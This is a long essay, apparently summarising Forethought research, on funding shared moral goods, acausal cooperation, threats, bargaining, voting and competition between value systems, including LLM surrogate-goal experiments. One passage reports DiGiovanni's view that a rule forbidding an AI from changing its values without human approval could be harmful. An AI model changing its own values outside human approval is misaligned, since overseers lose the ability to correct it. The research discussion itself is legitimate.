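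Forethought found similar faults in other voluntary schemes. In a dominant assurance contract, the organiser pays the signers a little if the deal fails. This makes signing slightly more attractive, but it doesn't deter a free-rider who hopes the deal will succeed without her. Quadratic funding attracts donors by matching their gifts, but someone has to supply the matching money. Forethought has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who paid before, and one of those might work.

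Superintelligent AI could make unanimous contracts less fragile by predicting exactly who would accept. It would also make a new kind of free-riding possible. If the organiser offers the contract only to people who care about the shared good, someone who wants the good without paying for it could alter her own mind so that she stops caring about it. The organiser would then leave her out and the others would pay, which is the outcome she originally wanted. Since everyone has the same incentive, everyone might stop caring, and nobody would fund the good.

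The organiser could respond by requiring everyone who ever cared to sign. If people knew this in advance, they would have no reason to change their values, because the deal would fail if they refused to sign. But people could try to change their values before the organiser committed to this rule, so the organiser would have to try to commit first. Forethought doesn't know whether this race has a good solution.

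### Taxation

Because of these problems, Forethought thinks government is currently the best way to fund moral public goods. A tax removes the temptation to hold out. Unlike a donor, a voter in the model who supports a one-dollar tax on everyone knows that if it passes, her dollar will come with 10 billion others. She would lose private goods worth 0.025 to her and gain 0.05 from the shared good, so she votes yes even though she cares about that good only slightly.

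Christiano makes the same point against the libertarian economist David Friedman, who had argued that donations can help the poor as well as taxes can. Christiano replies that the tax works because it is compulsory, since each noble is willing to pay only if the others have to pay too. The political philosopher Alan Patten reaches a related conclusion, arguing that a just state should help provide goods that markets would systematically undersupply, including some that matter only on particular conceptions of a good life.

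Taxation makes some people pay for things they don't value. Christiano would be happy to exempt the purely selfish, but a government can't identify them just by asking people whether they want to pay. A minority may also pay for the majority's shared goods and never get its own. Forethought would prefer a system in which any group could fund what its members value without charging anyone else, but the failure of voluntary contracts makes such a system hard to design.

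Social norms are the main alternative to both contracts and taxes. People contribute to avoid disapproval or to live up to their self-image. Forethought doubts that this would work beyond communities of hundreds or thousands. Norms are also hard to renegotiate when they require the wrong thing.

A government also solves free-riding only among its own citizens. Christiano imagines people in rich countries who care equally about themselves, their country and the world. Each country deciding alone might send 10% of its redistribution abroad, although all of them would prefer a treaty that committed everyone to 50%. Most rich countries have never met the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Each may be leaving aid to the others, or their voters may care very little about it. Millions of independent space settlements would have the same difficulty on a larger scale,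 so Forethought warns against dividing power among governments that nobody can tax.

### Cooperation without contact

A sole ruler has nobody on Earth to pool resources with, but some philosophers and researchers think he might be able to cooperate with partners he can never meet. Oesterheld (2017) set out this idea, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*.

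The argument starts with a game adapted from Hofstadter, in which 20 people each receive a letter and must answer C or D without talking to one another. Answering C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and answering D gives $5 to the player who chose it. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by answering D. But each player gets only $5 if all 20 answer D, compared with $38 if all 20 answer C.

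Now suppose the other 19 are exact copies of her, in identical circumstances. They will answer as she does, so she gets $38 if she answers C and $5 if she doesn't. Oesterheld therefore thinks she should answer C. Her answer is evidence of what the others will answer, though it doesn't cause them to cooperate. The same reasoning applies, with less force, to people who merely think about such choices similarly.

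On Earth, this evidence is usually too weak to matter. But the universe is probably vast and may be infinite, so it may contain enormous numbers of agents whose decisions resemble ours. Even a slight resemblance could then matter. If a person's choice to cooperate raises her estimate of the chance that each of a billion distant agents cooperates by one percentage point, she should expect 10 million more of them to do so.

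Forethought applies this to the ruler's spending. If he spends a dollar on simulations of himself, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are buying simulations of themselves, which are worthless to him unless those agents are his exact copies. If he spends it on something they all value, that is evidence that they are funding it too, and he cares about the result wherever it appears. His dollar is in effect multiplied by

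(correlated agents who value the shared good) ÷ (correlated agents who value his private good).

The ruler in the model valued the private good 5 billion times as much as the shared good, so he would switch to the shared good if this ratio were above 5 billion. Forethought suggests that it could exceed 10³⁰. Free-riding would disappear as well. In Oesterheld's example, Dennis would like the rational policy to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", but whatever leads him to exempt himself would lead a similar player, Dana, to exempt herself.

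All this depends on which theory of rational choice is right. According to causal decision theory, people should consider only what their actions bring about, and nothing the ruler does can affect a galaxy he will never reach. ECL needs a theory such as evidential decision theory, according to which people should judge an action by how well things are likely to go given that they perform it. The philosopher David Lewis complained that this amounts to managing the news, like an ostrich that would rather not know. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, find the charge questionable. They point out that someone working out how much she would gain from an action needs to consider only the worlds in which she performs it.

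Newcomb's problem is the best-known case in which the two theories disagree. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% gave the causal theory's answer and about 20% gave the other answer. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to side with the causal theory.

Even people who accept the evidential theory may have little reason to cooperate. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that agents may be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. That would shrink the multiplier, which should weight each agent by the strength of the correlation. Suppose that for every distant agent who shares the ruler's private values, a billion share only his concern for the shared good. The multiplier would be about a billion if his choice were equally strong evidence about both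 kinds of agent, but only about two if it were a billion times weaker as evidence about the second kind. Forethought's paper has coauthors who disagree about how closely agents' values are correlated with their ways of deciding.

Knowing too much about what others will do could also destroy the effect. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who predicts the players' answers almost perfectly tells each player that nearly all the others will defect. She then learns almost nothing new about the others from her own choice. A ruler whose AI systems could predict what distant civilizations do might be in the same position, unless he had committed to cooperate beforehand.

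The partners must also settle on what to do for one another without communicating. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows that they get the full gains from trade only if they all give the same weights to one another's values. Some groups could also do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating among themselves. A single good that everyone already values would make choosing the weights much easier, but the partners would still have to guess what it is.

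ECL is therefore a weak basis for trusting a sole ruler. It could have huge effects if its assumptions hold, but he would have to accept a disputed theory and believe that his choices are good evidence about what agents with very different private values choose. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and its predecessor did much of the work on ECL, but CLR no longer treats it as a research priority, according to its *Overview*.

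### What people would choose to fund

However people pool their resources, the future will be near-best only if what they fund is close to the best use of those resources. Forethought gives two examples of shared aims that could make the future worse than if people had failed to coordinate and spent the money on themselves. People might jointly pay to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, which would have negative value, or to keep huge regions of space untouched, which Forethought considers worth nothing. Forethought doesn't expect such cases to outweigh the good ones, because most people's values aren't directly opposed.

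People may also prefer to pool with those most like themselves. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a unit of resources at 1 if she spends it on herself, 0.01 if it benefits her nation, and 0.0001 if it goes to a good that everyone in the world values. She has a billion compatriots in a world of 10 billion people. For each unit she gives, pooling with her compatriots yields 1 billion × 0.01 = 10 million units of value to her, while pooling with the whole world yields 10 billion × 0.0001 = 1 million. She therefore joins the national fund, although she would have joined the worldwide fund if it had been the only one.

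Even a worldwide fund might not put resources to their best use. Humans may care most about minds like their own and pay for societies of happy humans, when other kinds of minds could get far more joy or fulfilment from the same resources. If ECL works, a wider range of minds would take part, and what they all value might be closer to what is best. But the cooperating civilizations might share little except a desire for survival, growth and knowledge, which are useful for almost any aim.

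If moral realism is true, many people might place at least a little value on the best use of resources because it is the best. By pooling their resources, they could direct most of what a civilization does toward that use, even if each of them cares about it only slightly. But if only one person in a million cares about it at all, pooling can at most lead those few to stop spending on themselves, and their fund will hold about a millionth of the world's resources.

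## How threats and voting rules could undo a compromise

Trade and joint funding both work better when people can make binding promises, but the same ability would let people make binding threats. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a great deal about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice could commit to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she would then use for things he considers worthless. Both parties to an ordinary trade are glad of it, but Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there, whether he gives in or refuses.

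### Telling threats from offers

Threats and offers can have the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion notes that a robber and a drug company could both propose "your money or your life", though the company may be offering to save the customer. The usual test compares the result of refusing with a baseline. Someone who refuses a robber gets hurt and so ends up worse off than normal, unlike someone who turns down a salesman.

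Philosophers disagree about the baseline for telling threats from offers. In a case from Robert Nozick, an owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout, describes Harry Frankfurt's "subtraction baseline", which compares the proposal with what would happen if the person making it were absent. Without the owner there would be no beating, so the proposal is a threat.

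Between people with different moral views, this test counts some ordinary trades as threats. Suppose Alice already mistreats animals because it is profitable, and Bob pays her to stop. He may still wish she had never existed, but this is an ordinary moral trade, like paying a friend to give up meat. In the original example, Alice has no interest in mistreating animals except to influence Bob, and she would have left them alone if she had never learned what he cared about. The difference depends on what Alice would have done anyway, which is the hardest thing to verify in a moral trade.

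### What a few threats would cost

Once Bob has refused, Alice gains nothing by carrying out her threat. But Bob will give in only if he believes she will carry it out, so she may commit to it in advance, and he may already have committed to refusing. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes how even advanced AI systems could make conflicting commitments. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both could lock in a demand for 60% of the same resource before discovering the conflict.

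Suppose that 1% of all resources go to carrying out threats, with the worst possible results, and the other 99% go to their best use. If goods and bads have equal weight, this future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, a loss of 2 percentage points. If bads have 100 times as much weight, it is worth 0.99 − (100 × 0.01) = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. On this second view, the future is near-best only if threats use less than about 0.5% of resources. Someone could hold such a view because they think suffering matters more than happiness, or because they think extreme suffering takes far fewer resources to create than anything equally good.

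An upper limit on value protects a future from threats only if we subtract the bads from the goods before applying the limit. Suppose a civilization produces 990,000 units of good and 10,000 units of bad, and value can't rise above 100. If we subtract first, the balance is 980,000, so the future scores 100. If we apply the limit to the goods alone, they count for 100. The bads then count for −100 if they have a matching limit, which leaves a total of zero, or for −10,000 if they have none, which leaves −9,900.

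The table gives Forethought's judgments about whether trade would lead to a near-best future, depending on which moral view is correct.

| Upper limit on value? | Weight of bads | Goods and bads summed | With a small rate of carried-out threats | With no such threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Similar to goods | Together | Likely | Likely |
| Yes | Much heavier | Together | Unlikely | Likely |
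| Yes | Either | Apart | Unlikely, and probably no better than nothing | Likely |
| No | Similar to goods | Either | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other views want compatible things | Unlikely unless other views want compatible things |
| No | Much heavier | Either | Unlikely | Unlikely unless other views want compatible things |

Views that set an upper limit on how good a future can be are the easiest to satisfy through trade, because a small share of resources may be enough. But on most of these views, a small share of resources can also do more harm than all the rest can make up for. Forethought concludes that preventing threats is worth a lot of effort and considerable sacrifice.

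Nobody knows how often threats would be carried out. Forethought says it hasn't looked into the issue closely, and that researchers publish little about it because learning about threats can make threats more likely. Threats would also do damage if they succeeded and never had to be carried out. People who hold the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion.

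### Giving threats a harmless target

One proposed remedy is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that someone gives their AI agent so that threats target it instead of what the person cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which likens the extra goal to a honeypot.

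In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe a case where Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob instructs his AI agent to take a threat to burn $100 just as seriously. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to herself and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing. In the earlier arithmetic, if people burned 1% of resources instead of using them to create suffering, the future would score 0.99 instead of −0.01 on the view that gives bads 100 times the weight.

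The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money, and tested whether language models responded to both in the same way. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Training the models on answers to the ordinary threats worked much better, as did a method in which a model detects a money-burning threat, rewrites it as an ordinary one, and answers the rewritten version without seeing the original.

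A surrogate goal should also have no effect when nobody is making a threat, because Bob doesn't want his agent to campaign against artists who burn banknotes. In 1,216 scenarios without threats, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, and training changed them by about 9%.

The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are old. Newer ones might do better, but they wouldn't solve every problem. The study was simpler than real disputes, because its agents could only give in or refuse, and each money-burning threat had an obvious ordinary equivalent. It also had no real threatener, so it couldn't show whether Alice would believe that Bob's agent cared about burned money, or whether she would bother to change her threat. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each threat is, which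 makes it hard to set the surrogate goal at the right strength.

Even a perfect surrogate goal leaves Alice just as able to extort resources. This is deliberate, because otherwise she would have no reason to switch to the harmless threat. Surrogate goals could therefore prevent the worst outcomes while letting ruthless people take most of what a scrupulous minority owns.

### Making conflict less destructive

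Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how people bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have bargained. For example, two rivals might agree to make the same demands as before but to settle any deadlock by simulating a war and honouring the result. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a possible historical precedent. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) develops a version called renegotiation, in which the parties' AI programs replace a wasteful outcome with one better for both sides, but only after the original demands have clashed.

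Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how such an agreement can work in a version of Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. In this version, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 points and the second none. The second player would never concede without an agreement, but the two could agree to use this option and share the points. Each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and the agreement assigns new payoffs to each pair of answers.

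| Answers | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 for daring, 1 for swerving | 5 for daring, 3 for swerving |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

If the players agreed only to prevent the crash, each would be more tempted to dare. The new payoffs avoid this because each is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This halves every gap between outcomes, so both players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. They don't need to agree on who would have won or what would be fair.

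Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several schemes on random games of seven sizes, with 50,000 games of each size. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. But it tended to make agreeing on one harder, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other.

In their most widely applicable scheme, the players agree always to take the actions that produce the most total value, and to pay each other so that they end up with the payoffs their answers would have given them. They sell the surplus to an outside buyer and split the price. A bargain among everyone who holds power has no outsiders, but groups with separate disputes could swap their surpluses.

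All these agreements assume that making conflict less destructive won't lead people to demand more. Negotiators who know that failure will lead only to a simulated war may become more aggressive, just as drivers with good insurance may take more risks. DiGiovanni suggests that each side will want proof that the other's demands are no higher than they would have been without the agreement. That could require checking how an AI system would have behaved in a situation that never arose. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards, which is less demanding than inspecting every plan in advance.

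DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early mistakes could prevent this. For example, a developer might adopt a seemingly prudent rule that forbids an AI system from changing its values without human approval. The rule would stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it couldn't reach any humans.

### Outlawing extortion

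A law against extortion could protect people's resources as well as stop threats from being carried out. Shavell (1993), in *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality*, argues that the law should punish blackmail for much the same reason as robbery, since both offenders threaten to make someone worse off unless they pay. People can then live as they like without having to pay others to keep quiet about lawful but embarrassing conduct.

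But it is hard to decide which threats the law should ban. An employee can legally threaten to resign unless she gets a raise, and a customer can threaten to shop elsewhere. It is usually a crime to demand money for not telling a man's wife about his affair, even though telling her is usually legal. Forethought notes that existing laws don't rule out every threat that could destroy value. It doubts that groups with very different values would all accept a system that did, or that such a system would last.

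The law could instead ban the harmful acts themselves. If nobody may mistreat animals, Alice can't legally threaten to do so. This would work well for acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as torture. But if the law banned whatever any group found abhorrent, hardly anything would be legal, since one group may regard another's worship as the worst thing in the universe. The law would have to ban some acts only when people use them to pressure others, so courts would need reliable evidence of motives. AI systems that could inspect one another might provide that evidence, but only if some authority could make everyone submit to inspection.

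### What majorities can ban

Even without threats, a collective decision could rule out the best futures. Under majority rule, people can ban something that matters little to them but a great deal to others. Forethought's example is the ban on distributing MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Most people don't value these drugs highly, but a minority does, and the drugs are arguably not very harmful to society.

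Suppose 99 people would each pay $1 to be rid of some activity, and one person would pay $1,000 to keep it. In a vote, he would lose 99 to 1. If they had to buy him out, they would offer at most $99, and he would refuse. The choice between voting and trade could also affect what happens to other galaxies. A majority content with the Milky Way might happily sell the rest to people who wanted to fill them with blissful digital minds. But if the majority could ban such minds everywhere by voting, it could act on even a mild distaste for them without paying anything.

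Funding moral public goods through taxation creates a problem, because a government that can tax a minority to fund what the majority values can often also ban what the minority values. A constitution could allow taxes and restrict bans, but a high enough tax has the same effect as a ban.

People may also vote to show loyalty to their group rather than to get a good result. Suppose a policy would be worth $100,000 to a voter, and her vote has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding the outcome. Her expected benefit from voting for it is one cent, so even slight disapproval from her friends could matter more. Voting generously, against her own interest, would also cost her only one cent in expectation. Large elections therefore make it equally easy to act on weak moral concerns and on group loyalty.

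### Satisfying preferences or pooling judgments

Forethought also distinguishes procedures for giving people what they want from procedures for combining their best guesses about what is right. Suppose 100 people must decide how to use 100 galaxies, and 60 favour art while 40 favour happiness. A rule that satisfies preferences might give 60 galaxies to art and 40 to happiness.

A rule that pools judgments treats each vote as evidence of which answer is correct. If one of the two answers is correct and each person independently has a 60% chance of finding it, a 60–40 split makes the odds about 3,300 to 1 that the majority is right. The rule would therefore give all 100 galaxies to art. Compared with dividing the galaxies in proportion to the votes, this captures all the available value instead of 60% if the majority is right, and none instead of 40% if it is wrong.

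As with agreement among AI advisers, though, these odds mean very little if people share the same sources of error. Pooling also requires people to report what they think is right, not what they want. And if there is no moral truth, the votes can't be evidence of a correct answer. Pooling relies on the majority being right, whereas dividing the galaxies would let a minority that is right act on its views in its own share.

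### The same bargain, before and after riches

The result of a bargain can depend heavily on when people make it, even under the same bargaining rule. One well-known rule, Nash bargaining, picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Suppose Ann and Ben bargain over 100 galaxies, each worth one point to either of them. Ann also wants a long and comfortable life, which is worth 1,000 points to her and uses almost no resources.

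If they bargain while Ann is poor and can get that life only through a deal, the product is (1,000 + *g*) × (100 − *g*), where *g* is the number of galaxies she receives. This is highest when *g* = 0, so Ben gets every galaxy and Ann gets her comfortable life, which is about 91% of the most she could have hoped for. If they bargain after Ann has become rich, she already has that life and can gain only galaxies. The product is then *g* × (100 − *g*), which is highest when each gets 50. If Ben holds the correct moral view, waiting until Ann is rich halves the value of the future.

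Threats can also affect the result by changing what happens if Ann and Ben fail to agree. Suppose Ann is already rich and can commit to making Ben 50 points worse off if there is no deal. Avoiding that loss now counts as part of his gain, so the rule maximises *g* × (150 − *g*). Ann gets 75 galaxies and Ben gets 25, even though she never carries out the threat. A bargaining rule would discourage such threats if it ignored any harm arranged to get better terms, but somebody would again have to judge people's motives.

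Early bargaining also lets people make deals before they know who will be powerful, when each has more reason to accept terms that benefit everyone. In Forethought's view, the start of rapid AI progress may be the last time people share this ignorance about some crucial and lasting outcomes. The same ignorance could help them agree to restrict threats and protect minorities, since anyone might later need the protection. But the people whose consent would matter most, those who already expect to be powerful, have less reason to agree.

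## Does competition favour good values?

Any bargain over the future depends on who has power when people make it. Competition between countries, companies, cultures and AI systems affects who has that power, and over a long enough time it could also change what the powerful value. A civilization that started with decent values might lose them because those with other values competed more successfully.

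In ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, Carlsmith describes two ways competition could lead to bad outcomes. In one, competition harms everyone who takes part, as in an arms race, and all of them would stop if they could be sure the others would too. In the other, some competitors win because their values are worse, and they have no wish to stop. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about the first kind, because nobody wants it and better ways of bargaining and making commitments could end it. He worries more about the second.

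### Races that harm everyone

The economist Robin Hanson described one such race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Settlers spread through space, and whoever reaches a region first can claim it. They can travel faster by burning more of the resources they find, so each burns resources to stay ahead, though all would rather go slower and have more left.

Suppose two fleets race for 100 galaxies, and a fleet that goes fast burns 30% of the resources in each galaxy it claims. If both go at the same speed, they claim 50 each. If only one goes fast, it claims all 100. The table shows how many galaxies' worth of resources each fleet has left.

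| | Left for a fast fleet | Left for a slow fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | – | 50 |
| Only one goes fast | 70 | 0 |
| Both go fast | 35 | – |

Each fleet has more left if it goes fast, whatever the other does. So both go fast and end up with 35, whereas a binding agreement to go slowly would have left them with 50.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi argues that competition has already produced at least one enormous change that nobody chose, the spread of farming. Farming yields more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers could support larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history,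 but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because humanity never decided to adopt it.

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen. Competition could do this by making some practice permanently advantageous, much as farming was for millennia, or by changing what people want. For example, if digital minds did most of the work, the ones that worked hardest might make the most copies of themselves. Over many generations, they could lose whatever didn't help them compete, such as an interest in music. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, their descendants might not be conscious at all.

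The account of farming is only a plausible reading of the evidence. As Assadi concedes in Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, no early farmers left written accounts saying they would rather have stayed hunter-gatherers. Farming also made cities and modern medicine possible, so a change that nobody chose can turn out well for people who live much later. Assadi's definition allows an evolutionary future to be good. But if near-best futures are a narrow target, competition would reach one only if the qualities that help people win closely matched those that make a future good.

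### What could prevent an evolutionary future?

Competition doesn't seem to control modern life very tightly. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and would help their economies. Many people choose to have no children. Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime", in which economies grow much faster than populations and people can keep habits that would once have ruined them.

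Assadi thinks the dreamtime may end. The laws of physics presumably limit how efficiently anyone can grow food or run a computer, so economic growth from better technology must eventually slow. Populations might still grow, especially if they included digital minds. If a digital mind and its copies doubled in number every month, there would be 4,096 of them after a year, and they might compete for work until their pay barely covered the cost of running them. Technology also changes so quickly now that a practice can become outdated before it spreads everywhere. If technology stopped changing, competition would have time to eliminate every practice that was even slightly less effective.

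Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future. The most obvious is a world government, which could ban a practice that gave its users an advantage but that nobody wanted to become universal. Countries might create one voluntarily, or one country might conquer the rest. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%. A similar leap could take the United States or China from about 15% to 95%. But the government would also have to last, because if it broke up after a million years, competition could still determine most of what followed.

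Strong coordination between independent groups could have the same effect. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for fishing spots, and moving along one spot each day, and they enforced these rules themselves. Countries have also cooperated to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Advanced AI might make much larger agreements enforceable, but Assadi doubts that rivals could easily trust an enforcer they had built together. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write code that looked harmless but would sabotage a nuclear inspection. The winning program could pass off an object containing very little fissile material as a genuine warhead.

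The remaining condition is a strong advantage for defence, which would let groups ignore their competitors. Before ships could reach them, hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans kept their way of life because farmers could not take their land. Distance might protect people in space too. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach.

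Assadi argues that an evolutionary future is hard to avoid if all three conditions fail. Anyone who accepts this can calculate a lower limit on its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

If each of the three conditions has an even chance of failing, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%. To get that lower limit below 1%, someone equally confident in all three conditions would have to be about 79% sure of each. The true probability could be higher than the limit, because a world government might fail to restrain competition or might not last. Ruling out an evolutionary future therefore takes a lot of confidence about things nobody can predict well, though the calculation doesn't show that such a future is likely.

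WAM-convergence would make coordination much easier, since people who all want the same outcome have no reason to cheat one another. But the convergence would have to include everyone powerful enough to start a race and survive the competition before they reached an agreement.

### When bad values have the advantage

The two fleets could agree to go slowly because both wanted to have resources left. Suppose one of them wants only territory and doesn't care what state it is in. It gets 50 galaxies whether both fleets go slowly or both go fast, so it gains nothing from the agreement. The other fleet could still get a truce by offering it 51, keeping 49 intact galaxies instead of the 35 it would have left after a race. But if the first fleet wants above all to expand as fast as possible, one extra galaxy won't persuade it to slow down.

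Carlsmith calls agents that value growth and consumption for their own sake "locusts". They are the clearest exception to the strategy-stealing assumption, under which agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and so have no built-in disadvantage. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states the assumption for people competing with AI systems that don't share their values. Under this version, whatever such a system does to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can use for any purpose.

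A utilitarian competing with an AI system that wants only paperclips can build the same factories, launch the same ships and sign the same treaties as its rival. They act differently only at the end, when one uses its resources to create happiness and the other makes paperclips. If they began with equal resources, each should end up with about half. Locusts are different because they keep expanding and never stop to use what they have. Carlsmith imagines that burning a whole galaxy might make the trip to the next one 1% faster. A locust would burn it, but someone who wanted the galaxy for anything, even paperclips, would refuse.

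Wei Dai questioned whether people could copy AI strategies. People make mistakes that an ideal planner wouldn't, and an AI assistant that deferred to those mistakes would fall behind AI systems that planned far ahead for themselves. Christiano replied that he meant an assistant that keeps its user in control and gathers resources for them, using everything its rivals know about which resources will matter. But he shared the worry that some people wouldn't care about the distant future, or would hand their resources to an AI system without anyone making sure its values were good.

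Good people may also refuse to copy a winning strategy because they object to it. Some won't lie, cheat or steal. Others wouldn't run an economy on the suffering of its workers, even if that were the most productive system. These constraints aren't always a disadvantage, since others prefer to trade with someone who keeps promises. But honesty helps much less against an opponent who can win without trading.

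Protecting people can be another disadvantage. A group that cares about biological humans has to keep them safe and supply them with food and air, while its rivals can use the same resources to grow. If the amount needed is fixed, it soon becomes a trivial share of a growing group's wealth. The disadvantage matters more if the amount rises with the group's wealth, because the group will then always grow more slowly than a rival that protects nobody.

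Groups that don't care what their successors value also save effort, because they can copy and modify their members freely without checking every new generation of AI systems and every distant colony for changes in values. Assadi thinks advanced AI might make values much easier to preserve, because AI systems don't have to die, can correct errors in what they store, and could be reset if their goals changed. Preserving values might then take little extra effort, though even a small disadvantage can add up over a long competition.

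### How far could a small lead go?

Suppose two groups start equally rich, but one group's wealth grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster. The slower group might be one that could grow at 10% a year but spends 1% of its returns on protecting people. With continuous growth, the faster-growing group has e^(0.001*t*) times as much wealth as the other after *t* years.

| Years | Ratio of wealth | Slower group's share |
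|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 5,000 | 148 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | about 22,000 | 0.005% |

After a century the difference is barely noticeable, but after 10,000 years the slower group has almost nothing. Ten thousand years is very short compared with the billions of years a civilization could spend spreading through space.

However, growth probably can't continue for that long. Even at 1% a year, 10,000 years of growth would multiply wealth by more than 10⁴³. If physical limits stopped growth after 1,000 years, the faster group would be only 2.7 times as rich as the slower one. After that, it could gain a larger share only by taking what the slower group had, so the slower group could survive indefinitely if it could defend its borders.

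One commenter on Carlsmith's argument puts the chance that space favours defence at about 80%. Whoever reaches a resource first could protect it with a small force, while an attacker would have to send a much larger one across an enormous distance. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people say this, since nobody has fought a war between stars. A strong defence would also be useless against some weapons, such as a chain reaction that destroyed whole regions of space.

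Even if defence is easy, it only protects territory a group already has. Suppose one fleet travels at 90% of the speed of light and another goes 1% faster. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the faster fleet would reach a galaxy a billion light-years away about 11 million years earlier, leaving plenty of time to fortify it. Locusts could therefore claim most unoccupied galaxies and then defend them as easily as anyone else could. To prevent this, people would have to agree on how to divide up the galaxies before the ships left, and have a way to enforce the agreement far from home.

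### Patient savers

Competition could also favour people with good values. Christiano's early hope for altruists who save relied on this possibility, and the economist Philip Trammell has made a related case for patient philanthropy. Most people would rather spend money on themselves now than leave it for strangers centuries from now. An altruist who cares equally about people in every century has less reason to spend soon and can let the money grow.

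Suppose all wealth earns 5% a year. Patient altruists own 1% of it and spend 1% of their holdings each year, while everyone else spends 4%. The altruists' wealth then grows at 4% a year and everyone else's at 1%. After 200 years the altruists own about 80% of all wealth, and after 300 years about 99%. If they held the correct moral view, most resources would then belong to people who wanted to use them well, even though nobody had changed their mind.

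But the fortune has to survive that long. If governments or thieves had a 3% chance of taking it each year, its chance of lasting 200 years would be about 1 in 440, which would roughly cancel the gain from saving. A fund's managers could also drift from its original purpose. Advanced AI might reduce both risks by enforcing the founder's instructions, but it would do so even if the instructions were foolish.

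Patience can also serve any aim. An AI system with the goal of making paperclips and no expected shutdown could be more patient than any altruist. Competition may therefore favour patient agents whether or not their values are good.

Taken far enough, selection for saving could also favour locusts, because wealth grows fastest when all of it is reinvested. An altruist who eventually pays for hospitals falls behind a miser who only reinvests. Assadi credits Shulman and Christiano with a possible solution, in which people with good values compete as hard as necessary at first and act on their values once their position is secure. This works only if the competition ends and their values survive until then.

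Moral realism doesn't guarantee that the winners of competition would have good values. Carlsmith compares morality with mathematics, which people usually need to get right in order to build powerful technology. If being wrong about one branch of mathematics made people more powerful, enough competition would produce minds that were brilliant at everything else and wrong about that branch. Similarly, a superintelligent mind might be able to recognise what is good, but competition could still weaken its belief in it or its desire to act on it. After a little competition, the winner might still care enough to stop and reflect, but after a very long contest, the winners might know what was best and have no interest in doing it.

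### Could competition produce good values again?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a more optimistic account in December 2025. He pointed out that many organisms live under extremely harsh competition without becoming identical. Plankton all compete for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain more by specialising in exploiting or resisting it, which reduces its advantage.

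Millidge argues that human values came from the same kind of competition. Groups that cooperate usually beat individuals who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection, loyalty and anger at cheats. Cultures then turned these feelings into ideas such as kindness, duty and justice, which people could teach to their children. Liberalism helped even larger groups to cooperate despite their members' different beliefs. If many AI systems had to live alongside one another, they might develop similar values for the same reasons.

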